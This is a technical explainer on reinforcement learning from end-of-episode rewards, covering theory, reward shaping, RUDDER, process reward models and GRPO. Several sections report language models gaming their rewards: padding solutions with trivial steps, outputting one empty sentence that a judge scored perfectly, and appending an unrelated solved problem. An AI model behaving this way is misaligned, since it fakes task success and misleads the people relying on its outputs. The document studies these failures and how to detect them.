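An agent can learn from even a single bit per episode. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) tell the agent only whether each attempt was "good" or "bad". They assume that a formula with unknown constants generates these labels, and give an efficient algorithm whose average loss shrinks towards zero. Suppose a rater calls an attempt good with a probability equal to its share of right choices. One label then reveals very little, but attempts with a right first choice are rated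 good slightly more often, and averaging over many attempts reveals the difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the approach to several grades, which are easy for people to give and carry more information than two.

### Which data are enough

Often the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot collect more, a setting called *offline* reinforcement learning. What it can learn then depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the data represent the behaviour of a better policy. The standard measure for a policy $\pi$ is

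$$C = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{\Pr(\pi \text{ takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h)}{\Pr(\text{the data policy takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h)}.$$

If coin flips produced the data for the total-score task, the best policy makes each right choice twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C = 2$. A stricter measure is the ratio between the probabilities of whole episodes. For ten choices, the ratio is 1,024, because the best policy always produces a sequence that coin flips produce once in 1,024 attempts.

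Researchers had generally expected learning from totals to require coverage of whole episodes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that coverage of single steps is enough when the goal is a sum. Their method fits step rewards to half of the recorded totals, uses them to fill in the missing rewards in the other half, and passes the result to any ordinary offline algorithm. With totals between 0 and 1, the fitted rewards misjudge a policy's value by at most about

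$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n}$$

after $n$ episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $H^3 C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The theorem also assumes *realizability*, which means that the true reward function is among the candidates the learner considers.

The result is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. A model may overrate one step by 0.3, underrate another by 0.3, and still predict every recorded total correctly. A different policy might combine steps whose errors do not cancel.

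A junction in a maze shows why this is less of a danger than it seems. Two corridors lead in, with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ in their fitted rewards, and two lead out, with errors $f_1$ and $f_2$. Suppose the model predicts the right total for three of the four routes. Its error on the fourth, which nobody has tried, is

$$e_2 + f_2 = (e_2 + f_1) + (e_1 + f_2) - (e_1 + f_1) = 0.$$

The argument works because different beginnings meet in the same state and different endings follow from it.

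Language models usually lack such junctions. If each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole answers. The pass rate limits this coverage. If the model that generated the data succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, any policy that always succeeds has a $C$ of at least 1,000. The equivalence between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but the guarantee is weak for both.

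Jia and colleagues infer that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably comes from limitations of the algorithms. Their theorem makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because the two kinds of feedback are equivalent only up to powers of the episode length $H$, and for an episode of 100 steps $H^3$ is a million.

### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine the worst-case price more exactly. They let each step earn up to 1, so that totals run from 0 to $H$, and prove that about

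$$\frac{H^4 C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

recorded episodes are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. They also prove that some tasks with $C \le 2$ require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, so no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $H$ in general. An earlier lower bound for step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ applies to the number of episodes. With the same number of episodes, the error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

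If totals run from 0 to 1 in both cases, Ren and Xie's requirement becomes $H^2 C/\varepsilon^2$, which is smaller than Jia and colleagues' by a factor of $H$. Ren and Xie's original result has the higher power of $H$, the fourth rather than the third, only because the units differ.

Their algorithm assumes realizability and *completeness*. Completeness means that if you compute the value of each action from any candidate reward and any candidate value function for the next state, the result is also a candidate value function. Without this condition, working backwards from the end can introduce an error at each step that more data will not remove. The algorithm is also *pessimistic*, meaning that it scores each policy with a low estimate that still fits the data, so a policy does not look good merely because little is known about it.

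The lower bound is based on a noisy version of the total-score task. Suppose a right choice earns 1 with probability 0.55, a wrong one earns 1 with probability 0.45, and the learner makes ten choices per episode by flipping a coin. The learner compares the average results after each option, looking for a difference of 0.1.

| What the learner sees | Standard deviation | Episodes until signal equals noise |
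|---|---|---|
| The reward for that step | 0.5 | 100 |
| The sum of the ten rewards | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| One label, 0 or 10, with the same average as the sum | 5 | 10,000 |

Ren and Xie use a label like the one in the last row, and attribute the extra factor of $H$ purely to compressing all the step rewards into one number. In this example, adding up the rewards multiplies the number of episodes needed by $H$, and replacing the sum with an all-or-none label multiplies it by $H$ again. Learning from step rewards takes only about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes here, so the lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ must come from harder tasks. The gap on a particular task can therefore differ from the gap between the two worst cases. A designer who can report the exact sum should do so.

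Both groups extend their results to comparisons, where the learner knows only which of two attempts a person preferred. Ren and Xie's bound keeps the same main dependence on $H$ but multiplies it by a constant that can be huge. In the usual model of such choices, an attempt that scores 10 units more wins 99.995% of the time, so the learner can infer almost nothing about the size of the gap from the result. If totals range over 10 units, this constant raises the number of episodes in the bound by a factor of about 44,000. The increase is much smaller when the attempts are close enough in quality for people sometimes to disagree.

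### When the learner collects its own data

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that has to explore. Their bound replaces coverage with *coverability*, $C_{\text{cov}}$, which is the coverage that the best possible dataset would give for all the policies under consideration. With realizability, completeness and totals between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs about

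$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $d$ is roughly the number of adjustable parameters in the candidate functions. This is about $H$ times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

In each round the algorithm picks the most optimistic combination of step rewards and values that fits the data reasonably well. It then runs episodes that follow the resulting policy for the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to $H$, with a fixed reference policy taking over for any remaining steps. Comparing these episodes helps show where the reward came from, much as changing one choice at a time did. The theorem shows how few episodes could be enough, but the search for the optimistic combination is too computationally inefficient to be practical for large networks. Chen and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for tasks in which each action has only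 one possible next state.

Choosing rewards and values together matters. Fitting the step rewards first and then optimizing against them seems natural, but Chen and colleagues show with a two-step task that it can fail forever. Only the second action matters, and two explanations of the rewards are possible:

| | Step 1 | Step 2, action A | Step 2, action B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
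| Explanation 1 (true) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Explanation 2 (false) | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A learner that starts with the false explanation chooses B and receives 0.39, exactly as it expected. It can repeat this a million times without finding any evidence against its belief. An optimistic learner sees that the true explanation also fits the data and predicts 0.40 for A, so it tries A once and learns which explanation is true. The terminal reward contains enough information in this task, and the first learner fails because of its algorithm.

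### A sum that hides the useful part

A goal that is a sum can still be very hard to learn from totals. Chen and colleagues prove this with another two-step task, in which the learner has to find a hidden direction in $d$-dimensional space. Let $x$ be the cosine of the angle between the direction it chooses and the hidden one, so that $x = 1$ is a perfect match. With a threshold of 0.6, the average rewards are

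$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big(1 + x + \max(0,\, x - 0.6)\big), \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13(1 - x).$$

Either reward works like the hints in a game of hot and cold, because it changes steadily as the learner gets closer. In the sum the hints cancel:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac13\big(2 + \max(0,\, x - 0.6)\big).$$

The total is 0.8 if the learner picks the hidden direction exactly, and 2/3 if it picks any direction that is not close to it. The learner chooses from a set of directions so far apart that every wrong choice earns 2/3, and the size of this set can grow exponentially with $d$. Learning from totals therefore takes exponentially many episodes in $d$, while learning from step rewards takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

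This is consistent with the favourable result, because coverability in this task is as large as the number of directions. With step rewards, a simple formula linking all the directions compensates for this, but reporting only the sum removes most of the information the learner could have used.

### Outcomes that are not sums

When every step has to succeed, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the data cover each single step well. Ren and Xie consider the all-or-nothing task with coin-flip data, where $C$ is only 2, and prove that any offline learner needs at least $2^{H-2}$ episodes to guarantee an expected loss below 1/8. That is 256 episodes for ten choices and about 280 trillion for fifty.

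The all-or-nothing reward becomes an ordinary sum if the state records whether the learner has made a mistake so far. The difficulty is then poor coverage, because the data almost never include the situation that matters, which is reaching the tenth choice without a mistake. A policy that chooses by coin flip gets there once in 512 episodes, while one that is right 90% of the time at each step would get there in 39% of episodes. The theorem also allows any sequence of choices to be the right one. If the same rule determined every choice, far fewer sequences would be possible.

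Ren and Xie define a coefficient $\kappa$ to compare other goals. It is large when very different step rewards lead to nearly the same outcomes. For the all-or-nothing task with $H$ choices, $\kappa$ is at least $H2^{H-1}$, which is 5,120 when $H = 10$. In another of their examples, a game ends at the first reward of zero or less. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 give a total of 1, and so do ten rewards of 0.1, although the first attempt failed at its third step and the second made steady progress.

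A good policy can be easy to find even when $\kappa$ is large. Ren and Xie also consider a goal that counts only the largest reward in an episode. If the last step always earns 1 and earlier steps always earn less, the outcome is 1 whatever the learner does. The outcome gives no information about the earlier rewards, so $\kappa$ is infinite, but every policy is equally good.

### Finding out why a learner fails

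These results suggest that when a learner gets feedback only at the end of an episode and does not improve, the cause may be the shape of the goal, the coverage of the data, or the algorithm.

To check how the goal depends on individual actions, a designer can change one action in each of several typical rollouts and see how often the outcome changes. It changes every time in the total-score task, but only about once in 512 tries in the all-or-nothing task with ten coin flips. When changes are that rare, a different algorithm is unlikely to help much, but feedback on steps or segments would help, as would a starting policy with a higher pass rate.

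Coverage is easiest to check against a known good solution, by counting how often each of the solution's actions occurs in the data in a similar situation. If the goal is a sum, the actions need not occur together in one episode. But if one of them never occurs, the learner needs more varied data. Adding step rewards to the existing episodes would not fill the gap, because none of those rewards would score the missing action.

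If the goal and the data both seem adequate, the designer can fit step rewards to the recorded totals and check whether they predict the totals of rollouts from a different policy. If they do, the recorded totals contain usable information, and if training on the fitted rewards then succeeds, the original algorithm was at fault. If the predictions are accurate only for the policy that produced the data, this suggests that the data cover too little behavior or that the candidate reward functions leave out the true one. Even when the predictions are good, the learner should occasionally try actions that the fitted rewards rate slightly lower, since errors in those rewards may otherwise never be found.

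## Adding rewards along the way without changing the goal

When a terminal reward is too rare or gives too little information, a designer can add smaller rewards before the end, a practice called *reward shaping*. The learner may then collect these rewards and neglect the goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in a loop and earn that reward on every lap.

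A language model exploited a similar loophole in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). A second model graded its solutions to mathematics problems. The grade for the whole solution made up 60% of the reward, and the share of steps marked correct made up the other 40%. The language model learned to split basic arithmetic into many tiny steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. If 4 of the 19 steps were wrong, adding 20 trivial correct ones would raise the share of correct steps from 79% to 90% without fixing any errors.

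### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known failures of this kind come from bonuses that lack a particular form. To get that form, the designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is usually higher for states that seem closer to success. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

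$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $H$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{H}\,\Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, and the starting term, $\Phi(s_1)$, is the same whatever the learner does. If the final term is zero, the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

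A maze has three cells, A, B and C, in a row before the exit, and a passage leads from C back to A, forming a loop. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. One designer gives a bonus of 0.5 for each step closer to the exit. Another uses potentials of 0 for A, 0.5 for B, 1 for C and 0 for the exit.

| Step | Task reward | Progress bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
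| A to B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.40 |
| C to exit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |
| C back to A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

With the progress bonus, walking straight out has a return of about 2.2 and circling forever has a return of 3.5, so the best policy never leaves the maze. With the potential-based bonus, the bonuses from one lap add up to 0.45 + 0.36 − 0.81 = 0. Walking out has a return of 0.81, the same as without any bonus. The step to the exit has a bonus of −1 because the learner has already received credit for getting close.

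Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus based on the state, the action and the next state will change the best behavior in some environment. Without discounting, if the bonuses around some loop of states add up to more than zero, a learner can gain reward by circling. If they add up to zero around every loop, the total bonus between two states is the same along every route, and that total defines a potential.

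#### What to do when the episode ends

The final term is zero if every state that ends an episode has a potential of zero. Suppose a pit next to cell A also ends the episode, and the designer gives it a potential of 1 because only a thin wall separates it from the exit. Falling into the pit then earns an immediate bonus of 0.9, more than the 0.81 for walking out.

Time limits cause the same problem. If the designer stops each attempt after 100 steps, a robot that is in C at that point keeps the bonus for getting there. The designer can prevent this by treating the cut-off as a move to a state with zero potential, which takes the bonus back. When there is no discounting, or when all episodes have the same length, the endings only need to share the same potential. With discounting and episodes of different lengths, a shared potential other than zero would favor finishing earlier or later. In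 a task that never ends, discounting makes the final term vanish as long as the potentials are bounded.

Because the bonus leaves the goal unchanged, it is also limited in how it can help. A learner that credits every action with the episode's total reward gains nothing, because the bonus shifts every total by the same amount. The bonus does help learners that credit each action only with the rewards that follow it. The shaped return from step $t$ onwards is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline and can reduce noise. The bonus also helps temporal-difference methods, which can learn from it immediately instead of waiting for the final reward to propagate back to earlier states.

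### A good potential contains much of the answer

The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, $v_*$. The expected reward for an action, including the bonus, is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\,v_*(s')\big] - v_*(s) = q_*(s, a) - v_*(s),$$

which is the action's advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so a learner that considers only the next reward chooses correctly. In the maze, the ideal potentials are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each step on the way out then earns exactly 0, while the step from C back to A earns −0.27.

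But a designer who knew the value function would not need to train anything. In the all-or-nothing task, the ideal potential is 1 until the first wrong choice and 0 afterwards, so the designer must already know all ten right choices to compute it.

In practice, designers use a rough guess for the potential. Ng and colleagues describe building potentials from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals the learner has reached. A poor guess leaves the best policy unchanged but can slow learning. For example, a potential based on straight-line distance rewards a robot for entering a dead end next to the exit, so the robot needs extra experience to learn to avoid it.

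Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial value estimates. The temporal-difference error shows why:

$$\big[r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a) = r + \gamma\,\big[Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s, a) + \Phi(s)\big].$$

A learner that starts with estimates $Q$ and receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with $Q + \Phi$ and receives no bonus. The potential is therefore an initial guess at the values, which the learner corrects with experience.

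*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses without this guarantee. One likely reason is that some bonuses reward behavior the designer wants for its own sake. A penalty for jerky movement, for example, is meant to change which way of walking is best, which a potential-based bonus cannot do.

### Paying for changes in the predicted return

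A learner can also work out the intermediate rewards from its own experience. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network on finished episodes to predict the return from the episode so far. It then removes the terminal reward and gives each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if it has picked up a key and opened a door. The network predicts 0.2 at the start, 0.7 once the agent has the key, and 1 when the door opens. RUDDER gives rewards of 0.2 at the start, 0.5 for the key, 0.3 for the door and 0 for the steps in between. If the agent picks up the key but never opens the door, the prediction falls to 0 and the agent loses the 0.7 it has received. A final correction covers any remaining prediction error, so the rewards always add up to the actual return and, without discounting,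 the best policy stays the same. If the predictions are exactly right, actions don't affect the expected sum of later rewards, so each action can be judged by its own average reward.

RUDDER thus learns something close to an ideal potential. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping with a fixed potential leaves the late reward in place, so learning can still be exponentially slow. This is a fair criticism of a poor potential, but the ideal potential cancels the late reward, as it does at the exit of the maze.

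The network may be able to predict the return from the last state alone. If that state shows the agent standing in the open doorway, the network can give no credit for the key. RUDDER therefore mainly gives the network the differences between consecutive states. The network is an LSTM, so it can register the key once and keep its prediction steady until something else changes.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small tasks with delays of different lengths. In one, an agent that visited a bomb to defuse it had a 50% chance of earning 1,000 at the end, but small immediate rewards encouraged it to run away. RUDDER learned faster than a search method, temporal-difference learning and learning from full returns, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

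The results on 52 Atari games were more modest. RUDDER learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 games and had the higher final score on 29. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would still win at least 29 games by chance about one time in four. Its gains were largest on four games, including Bowling, that the researchers picked for their delayed rewards. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not help when rewards are not delayed, that its network has trouble with very long sequences, and that it can create misleading rewards.

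Later methods mostly simplify how the return is split. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits step rewards by least squares, one that spreads the return evenly over all steps, and one that fits random parts of each episode. All of these learn from the task alone, so an agent that has almost never opened the door has little evidence that the key matters.

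### Letting a language model explain the outcome

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) replaces the trained predictor with a language model's general knowledge. Its *explanatory world model* reads the record of an episode, identifies the earlier events that contributed to each outcome and gives each event a weight from 0 to 1. A program then divides the reward in proportion to the weights. If a reward of 4 has two causes with weights of 0.9 and 0.3, they receive 3 and 1. The program can repeat the process for the causes of those causes without calling the model again. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model.

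In one episode of Crafter, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools, the terminal reward of 4 came from collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The first round of explanations moved the reward to these three achievements. A second round moved some of it to earlier actions that made those achievements possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe.

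To test the method, the researchers combined Crafter's achievement rewards into one reward at the end of the episode. PPO did little better than random play. They also compared the method with LaRe, which has a language model define features of the record and trains a network to relate them to the return. The two methods gave similar results in episodes of up to 150 steps, but with up to 1,000 steps, agents trained with explanations earned about twice as much reward as those trained with LaRe.

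In WordCraft, an agent combines items to make new ones and gets a reward only for making a target item. All the methods solved the version where the target took two combinations. When it took three, PPO ended only slightly above random play and LaRe barely learned, while the explanation-based method did almost as well as an oracle that knew the true recipes.

These are large gains, but both games suit a language model, which has already learned from its training text that a pickaxe is useful for getting stone. The Crafter experiments also used only one round of explanations, which mostly returns the reward to the achievements that originally earned it. The model had to recognize those achievements in the record, which is easier than discovering an unknown cause. The method did worse when Corcoll and colleagues hid the names of films in a simulated recommendation task. In a similar video task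 with anonymous items, it did worse than training on the original step rewards.

The rewards given along the way add up to the original return, but changing when they arrive can still change the best policy if future rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a reward of 1 from step 100 to step 1 raises its discounted value from 0.37 to 1.

Rewarding early steps for later successes can also remove the incentive to finish. Suppose the program moves the whole reward for opening a door back to picking up the key. Once the agent has the key, it gets no further reward whether or not it opens the door, so a learner that credits actions only with later rewards has no reason to open it. RUDDER avoids this by giving the reward for opening the door when the door opens. Corcoll and colleagues' program moves an event's entire share of the reward to earlier causes whenever it finds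 them and has rounds left, so deeper explanations carry this risk.

### Judging each step of reasoning

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the natural intermediate reward is a judgement of each step. A *process reward model* is a network that estimates whether a step is correct or useful, whereas an *outcome reward model* learns only from whether final answers were right.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and a set of grade-school math problems. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step.

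Feedback on steps hardly improved the final answers. Without a reward model, training on final answers left 23.5% of answers wrong, and imitating human solutions, which also counts as feedback on steps, left 22.3% wrong. The difference in reasoning was larger: among solutions with right answers, 19.8% had wrong steps after training on final answers, compared with 11.4% after imitating human solutions. These estimates of wrong steps are noisy because annotators often disagreed.

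The outcome reward model did surprisingly well. After reinforcement learning, the system that used it had 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% flawed solutions, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for the system that used the process reward model. Its judgements also agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. The researchers warn that this may be specific to their dataset, because in easy arithmetic, checking the steps may be the simplest way to predict whether the answer is right.

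In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems, a model based on GPT-4 and far more labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions. The solutions they chose to label were mainly wrong ones that their current process reward model rated highly, which they estimate made labelling 2.6 times as efficient. They scored a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct.

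The process reward model picked the best of many solutions to each problem, and its choice was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Because the two reward models had different training data, Lightman and colleagues also compared smaller models trained on identical solutions. The models trained with step labels did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato and colleagues found little difference because they had too few step labels.

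This is good evidence that step labels produce a better judge, but not that the judge makes a good reward, because Lightman and colleagues never used its scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. A judge that just selects among solutions is exposed only to mistakes the model already makes, whereas training on its score pushes the model toward mistakes the judge misses.

#### Estimating labels by continuing from each step

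Human labels are expensive, so researchers also estimate them automatically. The model finishes a partial solution several times, and the share of right answers is the score for that point. If 12 of 16 continuations succeed before a step and 4 of 16 succeed after it, the step probably did harm. This share estimates the value function, so rewarding each step by how much it changes the share is the same idea as RUDDER's. Uesato and colleagues train their outcome reward model on a cruder version, labeling every step of a solution as right or wrong based on its single final answer.

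The estimates require problems with known answers and a lot of computation. Running 16 continuations from each step of a 20-step solution takes 320 more attempts. Even then, the estimate for a step with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. On a problem the model never solves, every step scores zero. A wrong step can also score well if the model usually notices and corrects it, or reaches the right answer by luck.

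Rahman and colleagues report scores on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. Math-Shepherd, a reward model trained on labels estimated from continuations, scored 31.5, and a Qwen model trained on the labels of Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5. The two models started from different base models, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

#### Why DeepSeek did without step rewards

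In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using process reward models. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard to determine, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, using a learned judge makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining the judge takes more resources and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek accepted that such models are useful for choosing among finished answers but found that their benefit in large-scale training did not justify the extra resources.

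Later experiments give the clearest support for the concern about reward hacking. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems using only the scores of a process reward model. With one such reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When the researchers reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward on new problems disappeared, which means that much of the gain came from style.

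With the other judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This judge checks for wrong steps, and that sentence has none because it contains no mathematics. The problems were very hard for such a small model, and a reward for right answers might also have failed to raise its accuracy, but that would not explain why the judges gave high scores to worthless solutions.

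Rahman and colleagues found other loopholes. When they divided the step rewards by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step. When they did not check the format, the model added an unrelated problem it could already solve, and the judge gave full marks for that one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques was repeating the same criticism late in training, which raised its process reward but lowered its outcome reward.

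The way the designer combines the step scores affects which loophole the agent can exploit. If the reward is the share of steps that are correct, the agent can raise it by padding its answer with easy correct steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewarding each step with the logarithm of its probability of being correct. That logarithm is never above zero, so an extra step can lower the total reward but never raise it, which discourages padding but favours saying as little as possible.

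#### Evidence in favour

Rahman and colleagues also have the best recent result for a judge that checks steps. They generated 16 independent checks of each solution, took a majority vote on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on the results. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when trained on known final answers. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so one more solved problem raises those scores by over three points. But the model trained with the judge also scored higher on all six tests when the researchers averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

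However, although the judge examined the steps, the model received only a single number at the end, which was the judge's verdict on the whole solution. The judge's written explanations seem to have mattered most. On three of the tests, accuracy was 41.1% with a judge that explained each verdict, 34.0% with one that marked steps without explanation, and 33.5% with one that gave only a final verdict.

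Using the step marks for credit assignment raised performance on those three tests further, to 44.0%. This version ignored correct steps in failed solutions and incorrect steps in successful ones. Without a penalty for extra steps, it also led the model to pad its solutions. Step judgements can therefore improve training, but so far the gains depend on safeguards against the tricks the researchers noticed. Rewarding each step is not automatically better than rewarding the result, as the theory of outcome and process feedback also suggests.

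### Choosing extra feedback and watching for failure

A designer can limit the damage by keeping some feedback that the learner cannot game. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for programming tasks that counts the process reward only if the code runs correctly. Suppose a failure earns 0 and a success earns 1 plus up to 0.1 for good steps. Every successful attempt then earns more than any failed one. A policy could still increase its average reward by succeeding less often with better-looking steps, but it would lose at most about 9% of its successes. This reward gives no help until the learner succeeds.

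*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model using rewards from a judge that scored whole answers. The model eventually became much less accurate while its reward kept rising. Giving the judge the correct answers to 1% of the problems prevented this.

As with a novelty bonus, the designer should plot the step reward separately from final success, and measure success on problems outside the training set using a check that the judge does not influence. If the step reward rises while success does not, the learner is exploiting the extra reward, and more training will usually make this worse. Methods that preserve the total reward need a different check, because their step rewards cannot add up to more than the reward for the real outcome. When these methods fail, learning is typically no faster than with the terminal reward alone.

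| Source of the extra feedback | Main cost | Is the goal preserved? | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for progress | Very little | No | Bonuses rise while final success does not, often because the learner repeats one action |
| Potential-based bonus | A reasonable guess at each state's value | Yes, if the potential is zero at every ending | Learning is slower than without the bonus |
| Predicted return, as in RUDDER | A second network and varied finished episodes | Yes, without discounting | Predictions fail on new episodes, and irrelevant steps earn rewards |
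| A language model's explanations | A model call for each new episode | The total is, but discounting or paying too early can change what the agent learns | The benefit disappears when the names of items are hidden, or the agent prepares but does not finish |
| Continuations from each step | Hundreds of extra attempts per solution, and known answers | Yes, without discounting, if the designer pays only for changes in the estimate | Scores are all near zero, or vary widely when repeated |
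| A judge trained on human or automatic step labels | Up to hundreds of thousands of labels, and a judgement of every solution | No | Step reward rises while final success does not, with padded, repetitive or empty solutions |

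## Training language models from one reward at the end

In the most common way of training a language model to reason, the model writes thousands of tokens or makes a series of tool calls, such as web searches, and then a program marks the result pass or fail. This final reward is sparse on hard problems and provides at most one bit of information per attempt. The usual training method gives every token in an attempt the same credit. It has still produced large improvements, and researchers are now testing ways to assign credit more finely.

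### Group relative policy optimization

*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, judges each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem. PPO instead trains a critic to predict the return at every token. Wolfe, in *REINFORCE*, notes that this critic takes up as much memory as another copy of the language model. GRPO replaces it with a group average. One update has four steps:

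1. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts at one problem, often eight.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The training program turns the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

4. The program makes every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely in attempts with a negative one.

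Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

Every token gets the advantage computed for its whole attempt. If a successful solution contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the tokens in that mistake also get +1.73. If a failed solution contains nine correct steps and one mistake, the tokens in all ten steps get −0.58. As with REINFORCE, only averaging over many attempts separates the useful tokens from the others.

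For a group with $n^+$ successes and $n^-$ failures, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a success as $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$. A single success among eight attempts therefore gets an advantage of about +2.65, even if the model guessed. This can strongly reinforce bad reasoning that happened to end in the right answer.

GRPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can change the model. Let $w$ be a token's probability under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The token contributes the following amount to the total that training maximizes:

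$$\hat A\,\min(w,\ 1+\epsilon)\ \text{ if } \hat A > 0, \qquad \hat A\,\max(w,\ 1-\epsilon)\ \text{ if } \hat A < 0.$$

GRPO averages these amounts over the tokens in each attempt, then over the attempts, and often adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a successful attempt has no further effect once its probability has risen by 20%.

GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a failed attempt of 1,000. *DAPO* (2025), a popular variant, avoids this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group.

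### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the model. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the penalty for drifting can still change it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of such an uninformative group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

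For the all-or-nothing task with ten choices and groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance of each right choice | Pass rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.2% | Almost never |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 79.5% | Almost never |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | Almost never | 44.8% |

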